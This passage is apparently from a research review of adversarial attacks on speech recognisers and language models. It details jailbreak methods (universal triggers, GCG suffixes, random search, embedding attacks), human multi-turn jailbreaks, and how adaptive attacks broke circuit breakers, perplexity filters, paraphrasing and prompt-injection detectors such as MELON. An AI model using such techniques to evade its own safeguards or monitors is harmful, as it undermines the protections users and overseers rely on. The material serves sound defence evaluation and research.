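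The group also tried the temporal dependency detector, which compares the transcript of a recording's first half with the start of the full transcript. Yang and colleagues had reported a score of 0.936, but the group measured 0.527 on 266 altered recordings, little better than guessing. The group had first removed the recordings for which Google's recogniser returned no text. Two empty transcripts match perfectly, so keeping those recordings would have lowered the score further.

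The attacker in this test did not know about the detector, but changing the type of attack was enough to defeat it. The detector looks for a planted sentence that is missing when the first half of the recording is transcribed alone. This attack planted no sentence, and it damaged the transcript of the first half about as much whether or not the rest of the recording followed. A few months later, Tramèr and colleagues broke the detector with an attack designed to defeat it.

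### Why optimised attacks seldom transferred

An image attack built on one network often transfers to others, even very different ones. If optimised audio attacks also transferred, an attacker could prepare a sound on an open-source recogniser and play it to Alexa. For their 2020 survey, *SoK*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech with the same data, architecture and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

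They took 98 recordings that all the copies transcribed correctly and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on them with targets such as "open the door". None of the 17,243 resulting sounds produced its target on another copy, and the target was never among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts. This held even for copies trained with the same seed. To check whether the result was specific to that attack, they made 239,968 more sounds with projected gradient descent. They kept only sounds that the attacked copy transcribed with high confidence, since these are more likely to transfer, but none of them transferred.

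Some attacks transferred when the target transcript was very close to the original. When the attacker aimed for the transcript that the recogniser already ranked second, 6.5% of the quieter sounds and 40% of the louder ones worked on other copies of the recogniser.

According to *SoK*, graphics cards' calculations vary slightly from run to run, so even copies trained with the same seed learn different boundaries between transcripts. This explains why the copies differ, but not why the difference matters so much more for speech than for images, since image networks train on graphics cards too.

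The survey's measure of success may be part of the explanation. It defines transfer as a second model also making a mistake, but its experiments required the second model to output the attacker's exact sentence. If each of 20 characters had an independent 80% chance of carrying over, the whole phrase would carry over only about 1% of the time. *Catch Me If You Can* (Wu and Rajan, 2021) counted any wrong word as a success. By that measure, audio made with Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech also fooled the Sphinx recogniser 77% of the time and Google's 33% of the time. Wu and Rajan's targets were closer to the original sentences than "open the door" would be, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Still, the survey's result does not support the broad claim that audio attacks do not transfer.

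A 2021 survey whose title also begins with *SoK* offers another explanation, that the altered sounds were fitted too closely to one model. It cites *CommanderSong*, which added random noise during the search and got songs made for Kaldi to work on iFlytek, a commercial Chinese recogniser. The Florida group suspected that iFlytek's system was a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model. If so, the example is weak evidence that such attacks transfer to unrelated recognisers, but it would still matter to companies that build products on public models. Researchers still study transfer to fine-tuned recognisers, as in *TransferBreaker* (2026).

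*Devil's Whisper*, a 2020 attack that Hussain and colleagues describe, used a substitute model to optimise commands hidden in music, then played them to Google Home, Google Assistant, Cortana and Alexa. The paper reported success with 98% of its target commands, although the result depended on the volume, the distance and the brand of loudspeaker. According to the 2020 survey, the attack took about 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours.

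The Florida group concluded that poor transfer reduces the threat from white-box attacks, and advised researchers to work first on defences against attacks that already succeed without inside knowledge. This is reasonable advice about priorities. But their experiments covered one architecture and two attacks, so they show only that those attacks seldom carry a very different sentence from one copy of DeepSpeech to another. They say much less about an attacker who can query the target, and nothing about one who does not need gradients. The group's own estimates illustrate the last case. Words altered by deleting faint components for Google's phone-call recogniser would fool the other four recognisers 42% to 87% of the time. (These figures assume that a sound transfers if its distortion reaches the average that the second recogniser required.)

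### WaveGuard

The feature extraction that the Florida group exploited can also serve as a defence. Hussain and colleagues' detector, *WaveGuard*, compares transcripts of a recording before and after altering it. They tried five transformations, three of which are simple: rounding the samples, lowering the sampling rate and filtering out high and low frequencies.

The other two reduce the sound to a compact description of speech and rebuild it from that. One keeps only the strength of each band on the mel scale and has to guess the phases. The other, linear predictive coding, predicts each sample from the $p$ samples before it,

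$$x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\, x(n-k) + e(n),$$

where the coefficients $a_k$ describe the shape of the speaker's vocal tract and $e(n)$ is the sound that enters it. The defence keeps the coefficients and replaces $e(n)$ with random noise. To survive, an adversarial change has to alter the coefficients, and with them the speech itself.

In static tests all five looked excellent. For the adaptive test, the team asked for the target sentence $\tau$ from both versions of the recording, where $g$ is the transformation:

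$$\min_\delta \; c\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c_1\,\ell(x+\delta,\tau) + c_2\,\ell(g(x+\delta),\tau).$$

They raised the permitted distortion until the detector did no better than guessing. Without a defence, the attack needed a distortion of −45.3 dB.

| Transformation | Detection score, static test | Distortion that broke it | Extra cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.00 | −44.1 dB | 1.2 dB |
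| Rounding | 0.99 | −36.7 dB | 8.6 dB |
| Lower sampling rate | 1.00 | −32.7 dB | 12.6 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 1.00 | −16.7 dB | 28.6 dB |
| Mel scale and back | 1.00 | −15.1 dB | 30.2 dB |

The defences' static scores are almost identical, but an attacker who knows the defence must make the perturbation louder by anything from about 1 dB, which is negligible, to 30 dB. At −15 dB, a listener would probably notice the perturbation.

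In an appendix, Hussain and colleagues describe first attacking linear predictive coding with the simplest form of BPDA, which treats the slope of a step as 1 when it has no usable gradient. The detector caught every attempt, even when they allowed changes louder than the recording itself. Less careful researchers could have reported that the defence was unbreakable. The team decided instead that the attack was too weak, wrote a version of the transformation with a usable gradient, and broke the defence.

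Even the improved attack may have been far from the best possible. The team capped the largest change at 1,000, on a scale where 81 was enough to fool an undefended recogniser. Even so, the search often failed to produce the target transcription from the untransformed recording, evidently because it had difficulty satisfying both halves of the objective. The 30 dB is therefore what this particular attack needed, and a better search might need less.

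Wu and Rajan later tested WaveGuard with a different kind of attack, which finds the parts of a recording that louder sounds mask, then either deletes them or amplifies them to just below the point where people would hear them. The attack takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the recogniser. WaveGuard's detection score fell to between 0.52 and 0.56. It scored only 0.67 on Carlini and Wagner's attack, which Hussain and colleagues had detected almost perfectly. The choice of targets may account for much of that gap. Wu and Rajan used target sentences that differed from the original by a few words, which leaves little difference for a detector that compares transcripts to measure. Their attack was not designed to evade WaveGuard, so it does not show how well the best versions of WaveGuard would detect a stronger adaptive attack.

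### More training data

Google's phone-call recogniser, trained on noisy calls, resisted the Florida group's attack better than the company's standard one, but much more varied training data did not protect OpenAI's Whisper. Released in 2022, Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of recordings from the web, which helped it cope well with accents and background noise. Raphael Olivier and Bhiksha Raj tested it the same year in *There Is More Than One Kind of Robustness*, using white-box access to search for the rare sounds that make it fail. With changes 35 to 45 dB weaker than the speech, they could ruin Whisper's transcripts or make it output a sentence of their choice. At 35 dB, the change has about one three-thousandth of the recording's power.

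### Testing the whole system

*Light Commands*, another attack in the 2020 survey, used a laser to send commands to microphones from up to 110 metres away. As with the ultrasonic attacks, the flaw is in the microphone, so testing or retraining only the model would not fix it. *SoK* similarly argues that if feature extraction gives a distorted command and a normal one nearly the same features, training on the distorted one cannot teach the model to tell them apart. The survey therefore recommends defending each stage separately.

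The channel between attacker and device needs testing too. Of the 18 attacks in the survey, eight had worked through the air and only one, the Florida group's own, over a telephone network. But an attack may fail in one room because of its settings. When the group played its most distorted commands to a version of Kaldi, the system recognised none of them. It recognised all four after the group chose slightly less distorted ones.

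A defender also has to test several families of attack, because a defence that stops one may not stop the others. The survey found only one published defence against altered recordings, the temporal dependency detector, and an attack that deletes faint components of the audio got past it without being designed to. An attack family that fails against current products can also become a threat later. White-box attacks posed little direct threat to Alexa in 2020 because Amazon kept the model secret, but anyone can download Whisper's weights and use them to compute gradients for attacking a product built on them.

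## 2019 to 2024: jailbreak research begins and its first defences are broken

An attacker with a speech recogniser's weights can use the gradient to change every audio sample slightly. Researchers who attacked text models had to swap whole words or pieces of words, and for years their methods were much weaker. Jailbreak research grew out of those methods and, separately, out of people talking chatbots into breaking their rules.

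### Triggers that worked on any text

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short string of tokens that would mislead a model whatever text came with it. (NLP stands for natural language processing.) If $a$ is the trigger, $t$ an ordinary text from a collection $\mathcal{T}$ and $\tilde{y}$ the output that the attacker wants, they minimised

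$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[L(\tilde{y}, f(a; t))\right],$$

where $a; t$ means the trigger followed by the text. Qin and colleagues averaged over simulated rooms in the same way to make sounds that survived playback.

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. Wallace and colleagues used it to estimate how much the loss would change if they replaced a token with embedding $e$ by one with embedding $e'$:

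$$(e' - e)^\top \nabla_e L.$$

They computed this estimate for every token in the vocabulary, tested the most promising tokens on the model and repeated the process. Three words placed before film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A six-token trigger made GPT-2, then OpenAI's newest language model, write explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. A single loaded word from the trigger had that effect in only 2% of samples. The full trigger also worked in 58% of samples from a version of GPT-2 three times as large.

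GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse requests, so the trigger had no safeguard to overcome. Companies later added refusal training, and people got around it before automated attacks did.

### People who talked chatbots round

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues described writing malicious prompts to find a model's weaknesses as "red teaming", according to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023). After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, its users did much the same in public. Some got past its refusals by posing as researchers who studied harmful outputs.

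In 2023, Wei and colleagues sorted these early jailbreaks by cause, according to *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025). Some make the model's other abilities, such as following instructions, conflict with its safety training. Others use a domain that the model can handle but that its safety training did not cover.

Such explanations help a person write the next jailbreak, but they don't measure how robust a model is. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, noted that there were many anecdotes about jailbreaking but that it was difficult to study scientifically. They tried to do so with automated attacks descended from work like the 2019 triggers.

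### Testing the attack before trusting the model

Their main target was Vicuna, an open chatbot whose developers had fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model partly to avoid toxic output. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message but not change the markers that chat software inserts before the model's reply. An attack succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic word or phrase.

Carlini and colleagues tried two published search algorithms, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2 but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, where GBDA succeeded at most 1% of the time. ARCA also succeeded only 2% of the time on a LLaMA model with no safety training when the added tokens came before the user's question instead of after it. This suggests that ARCA's low success rate on Vicuna was due to the weakness of the attack rather than to safety training.

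In slides for his talk *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini gave two possible explanations for a failed attack, "The attack is bad" and "The alignment worked". To tell them apart, his team built test cases that they knew had a solution, following a method that Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed in 2022.

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia and put every possible short sequence of tokens in front of it, or a million random ones if there are too many.
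2. Record what GPT-2 outputs next in each case.
3. Keep the texts for which GPT-2 nearly always gives the same output but occasionally gives another.
4. Make the rarest output the target, and ask the attack to find any sequence that produces it.

For example, GPT-2 almost always outputs "Obama" after "Barack", but it may output a closing bracket if an earlier phrase has opened a square bracket just before the name. The team chose targets that appeared about once in a million tries. A brute-force search solves every case by construction, but ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, ARCA still solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

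The 2019 guidelines on testing defences had advised researchers to try any new attack on a defence known to be weak. Carlini and colleagues applied the same check to text and made it more precise, because they could show the solution an attack had missed. *Houdini* had no such check in 2017, when its targeted attack on speech failed.

The test cases used only GPT-2, because brute force required too much compute on larger models. Their targets were also harmless. The test cases proved that the algorithms miss solutions, but they could not prove that any solution existed for Vicuna.

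Attacks using images gave better evidence for that. Some chatbots accept an image along with text, and an image encoder turns it into embeddings that the language model processes like word embeddings. Carlini and colleagues attacked three such open models with projected gradient descent, using at most 500 steps. They made the models produce the chosen toxic text every time, with only slight changes to the starting image. Some of these chatbots were built on Vicuna, which text attacks had barely affected.

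An image can give the model embeddings that no word has, so this success did not guarantee that a text attack existed. The team therefore conjectured that better search algorithms might find harmful prompts in text alone. They warned in the abstract that the failure of existing attacks "should not be seen as proof" of robustness. Three months later, the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) cited the paper as evidence that aligned models "can effectively counter" a wide range of white-box text attacks, although better search algorithms had already found harmful text prompts by then.

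### What the suffix attack optimised

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Carlini and Milad Nasr, published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described a text attack that worked. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a 20-token suffix that usually looks like gibberish. Choosing a loss function for this attack is harder than in speech, where the attacker wants the system to output one exact sentence. A harmful question has many possible answers, and the attacker may not know any of them.

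Zou and colleagues aimed only for the opening of the reply, a phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. If $x$ is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ are the tokens of that opening, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

A model that begins its reply by agreeing usually goes on to answer. The loss measures only how likely the model is to begin this way, so a low loss does not guarantee the harmful reply the attacker wants.

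The attacker can compute the gradient of this loss exactly, but a gradient describes only very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. Suppose the loss on the straight line from the current token to a candidate is $2 - s + 3s^2$, where $s = 0$ is the current token and $s = 1$ the candidate. The slope at the start is $-1$, so the predicted loss after the swap is 1, down from 2, but the actual loss is 4. Someone altering a sound could stop at $s = 1/6$, where the loss is slightly lower than at the start, but no token exists there.

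For this reason the attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. At each step it shortlists 256 for every position in the suffix, picks 512 of these swaps at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix and keeps the best one. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single swaps, so each step tries fewer than one in a thousand of them. There are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes.

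In the hardest test, the model had to output a given harmful string exactly. GCG succeeded on 88% of 100 strings with Vicuna and on 57% with Meta's Llama 2. GBDA, the weaker of the two algorithms in the earlier paper, scored zero on both. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, scored 25% and 3%. AutoPrompt and GCG ran the model equally often, and differ mainly in that AutoPrompt chooses one position at each step and considers swaps only there. A tester who had used only AutoPrompt would have reported that Llama 2 resisted 97% of attacks.

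Suffixes made on Vicuna and a similar open model also worked on commercial chatbots. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each of 388 requests and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. It succeeded on 86.6% of requests with GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which probably explains much of the difference in rates. The makers of all three commercial models have long since replaced them.

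Speech attacks had transferred far less well in the tests by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues. But those tests required an attack to produce one exact sentence, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the model gives any answer that complies. This looser goal makes it easier for jailbreaks to transfer, but it also makes it harder to judge whether they succeeded.

Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had built such an attack before, since its parts were already known. They suspected that earlier researchers had concentrated on fooling text classifiers, where the altered text had to keep its original meaning, so a string of gibberish would have been a poor demonstration. Jailbreak prompts can include gibberish because they don't have to preserve an original meaning.

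### When a failed search looks like a robust model

Because text search is weak, a tester can conclude less from a failed attack on a language model than from one on an image classifier. With images, a standard attack almost always succeeds on an undefended network, so if it fails after a defence is added, the defence has either removed adversarial examples or hidden them. With text in 2023, the attack often failed even without a defence, so a defence could bring the success rate close to zero by making the search only slightly harder.

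A defence could make working prompts harder to find by also requiring them to read like normal language. A token swap that lowers the loss may then make the text less natural, and few swaps improve both. A defence can also rewrite the prompt unpredictably, so that a suffix tuned to the exact tokens no longer fits. Or its designers can train the model to refuse prompts that look like one known attack. In all these cases, many working prompts may still exist.

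The result resembles gradient masking, but the cause is partly different. In an ordinary language model, the gradient is already a poor guide to the nearest working prompt, because prompts consist of discrete tokens. A text defence may therefore benefit from misleading gradients that its designers did nothing to cause.

This makes some of the usual warning signs less reliable. In text, an attack without gradients may beat one that uses them because the gradients were never much use. The failure of an attack with no size limit is not a clear sign either, since jailbreaks never have a size limit and the algorithms of early 2023 often failed even on models with no defence.

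A tester with the model's weights can make the unlimited attack informative again by optimising the embeddings directly, without requiring them to match real tokens. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) did this to Llama 2 in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, and made it begin its reply with the chosen phrase for every harmful request in the test set, after an average of 8.8 steps. If an embedding attack fails on a defended model, the tester should suspect a faulty attack or gradient masking. If it succeeds where token search fails, the model can still produce the harmful answer, but the test does not show whether real tokens can elicit it.

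Schwinn and colleagues published these results in October 2023 as part of a warning that language model research was about to repeat the faulty tests of image research. They also bypassed one of the first defences, which its designers had described as certified. The defence uses a second model to check whether any part of the prompt is a harmful request. Since the original request is always one of those parts, adding a suffix cannot hide it. Schwinn and colleagues replaced the harmful words in one request with vague ones and optimised a suffix that restored the harmful meaning. The second model flagged neither the reworded request nor the suffix, and the target model answered. The defence's proof remained valid, but it covered only attacks that leave an openly harmful request in the prompt.

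### Filters, paraphrases and adversarial training

Jain and colleagues adapted the main types of image defence to text within about two months of the GCG paper. They described these defences as baselines and attacked most of them using knowledge of how they worked.

The first was a filter that rejects unnatural text. It measures perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each token easy to predict from those before it. A prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens passes if

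$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) < T.$$

A stricter version applies the test to every stretch of ten tokens. Jain and colleagues set the threshold $T$ just high enough to let through all the plain harmful requests in the test set. Both versions caught nearly every GCG prompt, but the stricter one also rejected about 9% of harmless prompts.

For the adaptive test, the researchers added perplexity to the attacker's loss. When they gave perplexity a small weight, the attack nearly always got past the simple filter but passed the stricter filter only about 20% of the time. With a larger weight, the prompts stopped working as jailbreaks. The researchers concluded that filters might be stronger for language than for images, where attackers can easily satisfy two conditions at once.

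They also found that shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the adaptive attack's success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed the stricter filter from 17% to 32%. Since such a simple change helped so much, the attack could probably still be improved a lot.

In the second defence, ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt before the target model received it. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the target answered.

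| Target model | No suffix | GCG suffix | GCG suffix, then paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect, but it lowered the quality of answers to harmless prompts by roughly 10% to 15%. It did little for Alpaca, which answered nearly all harmful prompts even without the suffix. Jain and colleagues then used GCG to attack the paraphraser, and found a prompt that it turned into an adversarial string of their choice, token for token. The attack required access to the paraphraser's weights, and they demonstrated it on one string.

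A third defence split tokens into smaller pieces at random. It lowered GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52% but raised it on a third model, Falcon, from 70% to 78%. The last defence was adversarial training. Making one GCG prompt could take hours, so the team could not generate new ones at every training step, as image researchers do. They instead trained on human-written attacks from Ganguli and colleagues, and GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

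Jain and colleagues also questioned whether the standards of image research suited language models. Companies keep their models' weights secret, and someone who has the weights can remove a model's refusals by further training, without any jailbreak. They proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change to the input, and counting a defence as useful if it makes attacks require much more computation. This threat model is reasonable for a commercial chatbot, but the computation an attack requires depends on the best algorithm known at the time. They acknowledged that the weakness of text search "may rapidly change in the future", or may not.

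Attacks that produce prompts with low perplexity soon appeared. Andriushchenko and colleagues list two from the same year, by Liu and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. Other attacks had a second language model rewrite the request in fluent prose, which a perplexity filter does not catch and which should also survive a paraphrase better than gibberish does. By June 2024, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) described perplexity filters as effective only against attacks that do not adapt to them.

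### Random search and the model trained against GCG

In a paper first circulated in April 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues described a strong attack that needed the probabilities of output tokens, which OpenAI's interface supplied, but no gradient. They wrote a prompt template by hand, sometimes a different one for each model, and added a 25-token suffix. They then changed a few of the suffix's tokens at random and kept the change if it made the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeing word.

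On 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time on Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and several other models. A tester could easily have stopped too soon, because earlier versions of the attack did much worse. On the smallest Llama 2 model, the template alone never worked, and adding random search raised the success rate to about half. Starting the search for each hard request from a suffix that had worked on an easier one raised it to 100%. On GPT-4o, the standard template scored at or near zero, even with random search. A template written for that model scored 72%, and adding random search raised that to 100%.

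Anthropic did not give users its Claude models' probabilities, but it let them write the beginning of a model's reply, which was enough for attacks to reach a 100% success rate. That figure is too high for Claude 2.1, because the judge wrongly counted about a fifth of the replies as successes.

The most instructive target was R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained on GCG attacks, using the kind of adversarial training that Jain and colleagues had found required too much computation. In its developers' tests, GCG succeeded against R2D2 6% of the time, while two attacks that use a language model to rewrite the request succeeded 48% and 61% of the time. The standard template with random search did little better than GCG, at 12%.

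Andriushchenko and colleagues reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one form of prompt, a request followed by a strange suffix. They switched to a template that shows the model an example to imitate, which succeeded 90% of the time alone and 100% with random search, although it worked less well on models such as Llama 2. Adversarial training had held up better on images, but there the attackers had to stay within the same distortion limit as the training examples. Jailbreakers have no such limit and can use forms of attack that were not in the model's training.

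Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that testing with even a large set of static attacks can greatly overestimate robustness. Their own attack, which allowed up to 10,000 steps and ten restarts per request, had a success rate of 100%, but that figure alone does not show which model was harder to break. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem in their re-test of the speech detector by reporting the extra distortion. Text has no comparable measure, so a tester would have to report the number of queries instead.

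### Circuit breakers

Andriushchenko also co-wrote the circuit breakers paper, which proposed a defence. Andy Zou, who led the work on GCG, led this work too. Whatever prompt a jailbreaker uses, the model has to pass through certain internal states, or representations, to write a harmful answer. The idea was to disrupt those states instead of countering particular attacks.

Let $r(x)$ be the original model's representation of a text and $r'(x)$ that of the model in training. On harmful texts, training minimises

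$$\max\left(0,\; \cos\left(r(x), r'(x)\right)\right),$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two representations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On harmless texts, it minimises the distance $\lVert r(x) - r'(x) \rVert_2$, which keeps the model useful. A model that starts a harmful answer then tends to break off or produce nonsense.

Zou and colleagues tested the defence under ten conditions, from plain requests to white-box attacks. On Llama 3, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the rate for GCG fell from 44.5% to 2.5%, with almost no loss of general ability. They also included an attack on the embeddings, a stronger test than most defences of the time had faced, which succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral. But they had chosen the defence's settings using static attacks, and they considered only single-turn conversations.

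The 9.6% success rate looked suspiciously low to anyone familiar with image defences, because an attack that can set the embeddings to any values should nearly always succeed. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made this point about a month later in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, and changed three things in the original attack. They used only the sign of the gradient at each step, because the old version was very sensitive to step size. They started from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of x's, which the model had tended to repeat. These two changes raised the success rate to 51.7% on Llama 3 and 57.2% on Mistral. When they also sampled 20 replies over the course of each attack instead of relying on one, the rate reached 100% on both models.

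The last change also loosened the measure of success, since one harmful reply in 20 now counted as a success. This seems fair, because a real attacker can also pick the best of 20 replies, but it means a better search explains only part of the rise from 9.6% to 100%. Schwinn and Geisler checked samples by hand and found that the automatic judge had missed more successes than it had reported falsely.

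The logic is slightly weaker than for images, where an unlimited attacker can swap in a different picture. No equally simple argument guarantees that some input will make a language model write a harmful answer, and Schwinn and Geisler acknowledged that the rule might not carry over. They also called the embedding attack unrealistic for closed models and recommended it mainly as a sanity check. In this case the check gave the correct result. The researchers behind circuit breakers had released their code and models and helped with the re-test, so it took weeks, whereas about two years passed before the 2018 speech detector was tested a second time. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences, including circuit breakers.

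### People against automated attacks

Schwinn and Geisler's result applied to attackers who hold the weights. Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested circuit breakers and three other defences against experienced red teamers they had hired, who had only a chat window but could send as many messages as they liked in a conversation. Up to three red teamers tried each of 240 harmful requests. Each person had at most 30 minutes per request and did not know what the others had tried. An attempt counted as a success only if human reviewers and GPT-4o both confirmed it.

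For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks, including GCG. They tested all four defences on versions of Llama 3. The figures are the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT, adversarial training on internal states | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
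| DeRTa, training on example replies | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet, circuit breakers with further controls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |

Cygnet's developers kept it closed, so its automated figures come from their own paper and are not strictly comparable. Even so, Cygnet did better than plain circuit breakers against automated attacks, but people broke it more often. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average.

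The team also tested a model whose developers had tried to erase its hazardous biological knowledge. People recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, though this took them 240 hours in total. The six automated attacks together recovered answers to 25.6%.

Li and colleagues warned against comparing the human and automated rates too closely, because the two kinds of attack differed in several ways. The human red teamers had more turns as well as more ingenuity, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. They could also read each refusal and change their approach in the next message. The automated attacks were weaker than they could have been. They optimised their prompts on the open defended models, but they ran with a benchmark's default settings, and nobody had redesigned them for the defences.

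## 2025 and 2026: twelve defences re-tested, and how testing has changed

In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and 11 other researchers tested 12 recent language model defences by tuning attacks against each one, roughly as Athalye and colleagues had done for image classifiers in 2018. Two of the defences aim to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten aim to stop prompt injections, which reach the model through outside text. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, appeared in 2026 at the USENIX Security conference, where Carlini and others had presented hidden voice commands ten years earlier.

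### Why testing had got worse

Nasr and colleagues point out that in ordinary computer security, people find most of the important attacks and use software as an aid. Image researchers came to rely on an algorithm, projected gradient descent, because it takes little compute and breaks image defences more reliably than any person could. Researchers who moved on to language models still expected an algorithm to find attacks, but the algorithms for text were slow and unreliable. GCG, a suffix attack from 2023, runs the target model 256,000 times to tune one short suffix.

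Many testers therefore used easier methods. They replayed jailbreak prompts that had worked on older models, or ran an attack like GCG with little computation and without adapting it to the defence. Such tests have neither the strong algorithms of image research nor the ingenuity of a human attacker, so Nasr and colleagues consider them worse than what image researchers did a decade earlier. They support this claim with examples rather than a count like the one Tramèr's team made for image defences in 2020. There were exceptions, such as the adaptive tests of filters and paraphrasing in 2023. The re-tests are better evidence for the claim than the historical comparison.

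### Searching with models and with people

All the team's attacks repeat one loop.

1. Propose some candidate texts.
2. Score each one by how close the defended system came to doing what the attacker wants.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Use them to improve the next proposals, and go back to the first step.

Both GCG and human attackers fit this description. The team used GCG against only one defence because they consider gradients too unreliable for text. Their reinforcement learning attack uses a language model without safety training as the attacker. It writes a candidate, receives the response and the score, and tries again, five times per session. After 32 sessions on a case, the team adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. They also gave this attacker the methods section of the defence's paper.

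The search attack does not change any weights. One language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, and another rates the results from 1 to 10. The search needs these ratings because success or failure alone would not show whether it was making progress. An attacker on a speech recogniser could watch the loss fall step by step, but when an agent ignores a planted instruction, the attacker learns little about how close the agent came to obeying. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.

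The human attacks came from an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants typed a text, watched the agent reason and act on it, and tried again. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, which rewarded short attacks. The organisers didn't tell contestants which systems had a defence, so people adapted to what they saw rather than to a published design.

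### What happened to the defences

Most of the tests ran on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant with tools such as email and a calendar. The user gives the assistant one task, a planted text contains instructions for another, and a program checks whether the assistant carried out the planted task. The static test uses the fixed attack texts that come with AgentDojo.

The first eight rows of the table are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. MetaSecAlign is a separate model, and its static figure comes from its developers. The static figure for circuit breakers is the average over ten conditions that their developers reported for Llama 3. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the system completed when nobody attacked it.

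| Defence | Static or original test | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% | 73% |
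| Circuit breakers | 3.8% | 100% | – |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Nasr and colleagues write that static attacks on these two succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but that figure comes from Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign's model. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely affected even the static attack. A third prompting defence, RPO, adds a protective prompt that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks, but the reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time.

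MetaSecAlign, StruQ and circuit breakers rely on training the model with examples of attacks. StruQ failed in every case the team tried. Schwinn and Geisler had already reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers in 2024, but they did it by setting the model's embeddings directly, which left open whether any real text could do the same. The 2025 attack showed that real text could.

The four detectors classify text as safe or dangerous, and most are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Many of the texts that got past them read like routine office notes about a new company procedure. To catch those, a detector would also have to flag a lot of harmless mail, and two of the four already cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

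The last two defences keep a secret from the attacker. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and raises an alarm if the model fails to repeat it. The attack redefined the user's task in innocent terms, without interfering with the secret word. MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action, because only a planted instruction should produce the same action under both requests. On Llama 3.3, a search given no information about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time. When given a description of the defence, the search found texts that applied only during the user's real task, and success rose to 95%. Keeping the cut point secret had not protected the 2018 speech detector any better.

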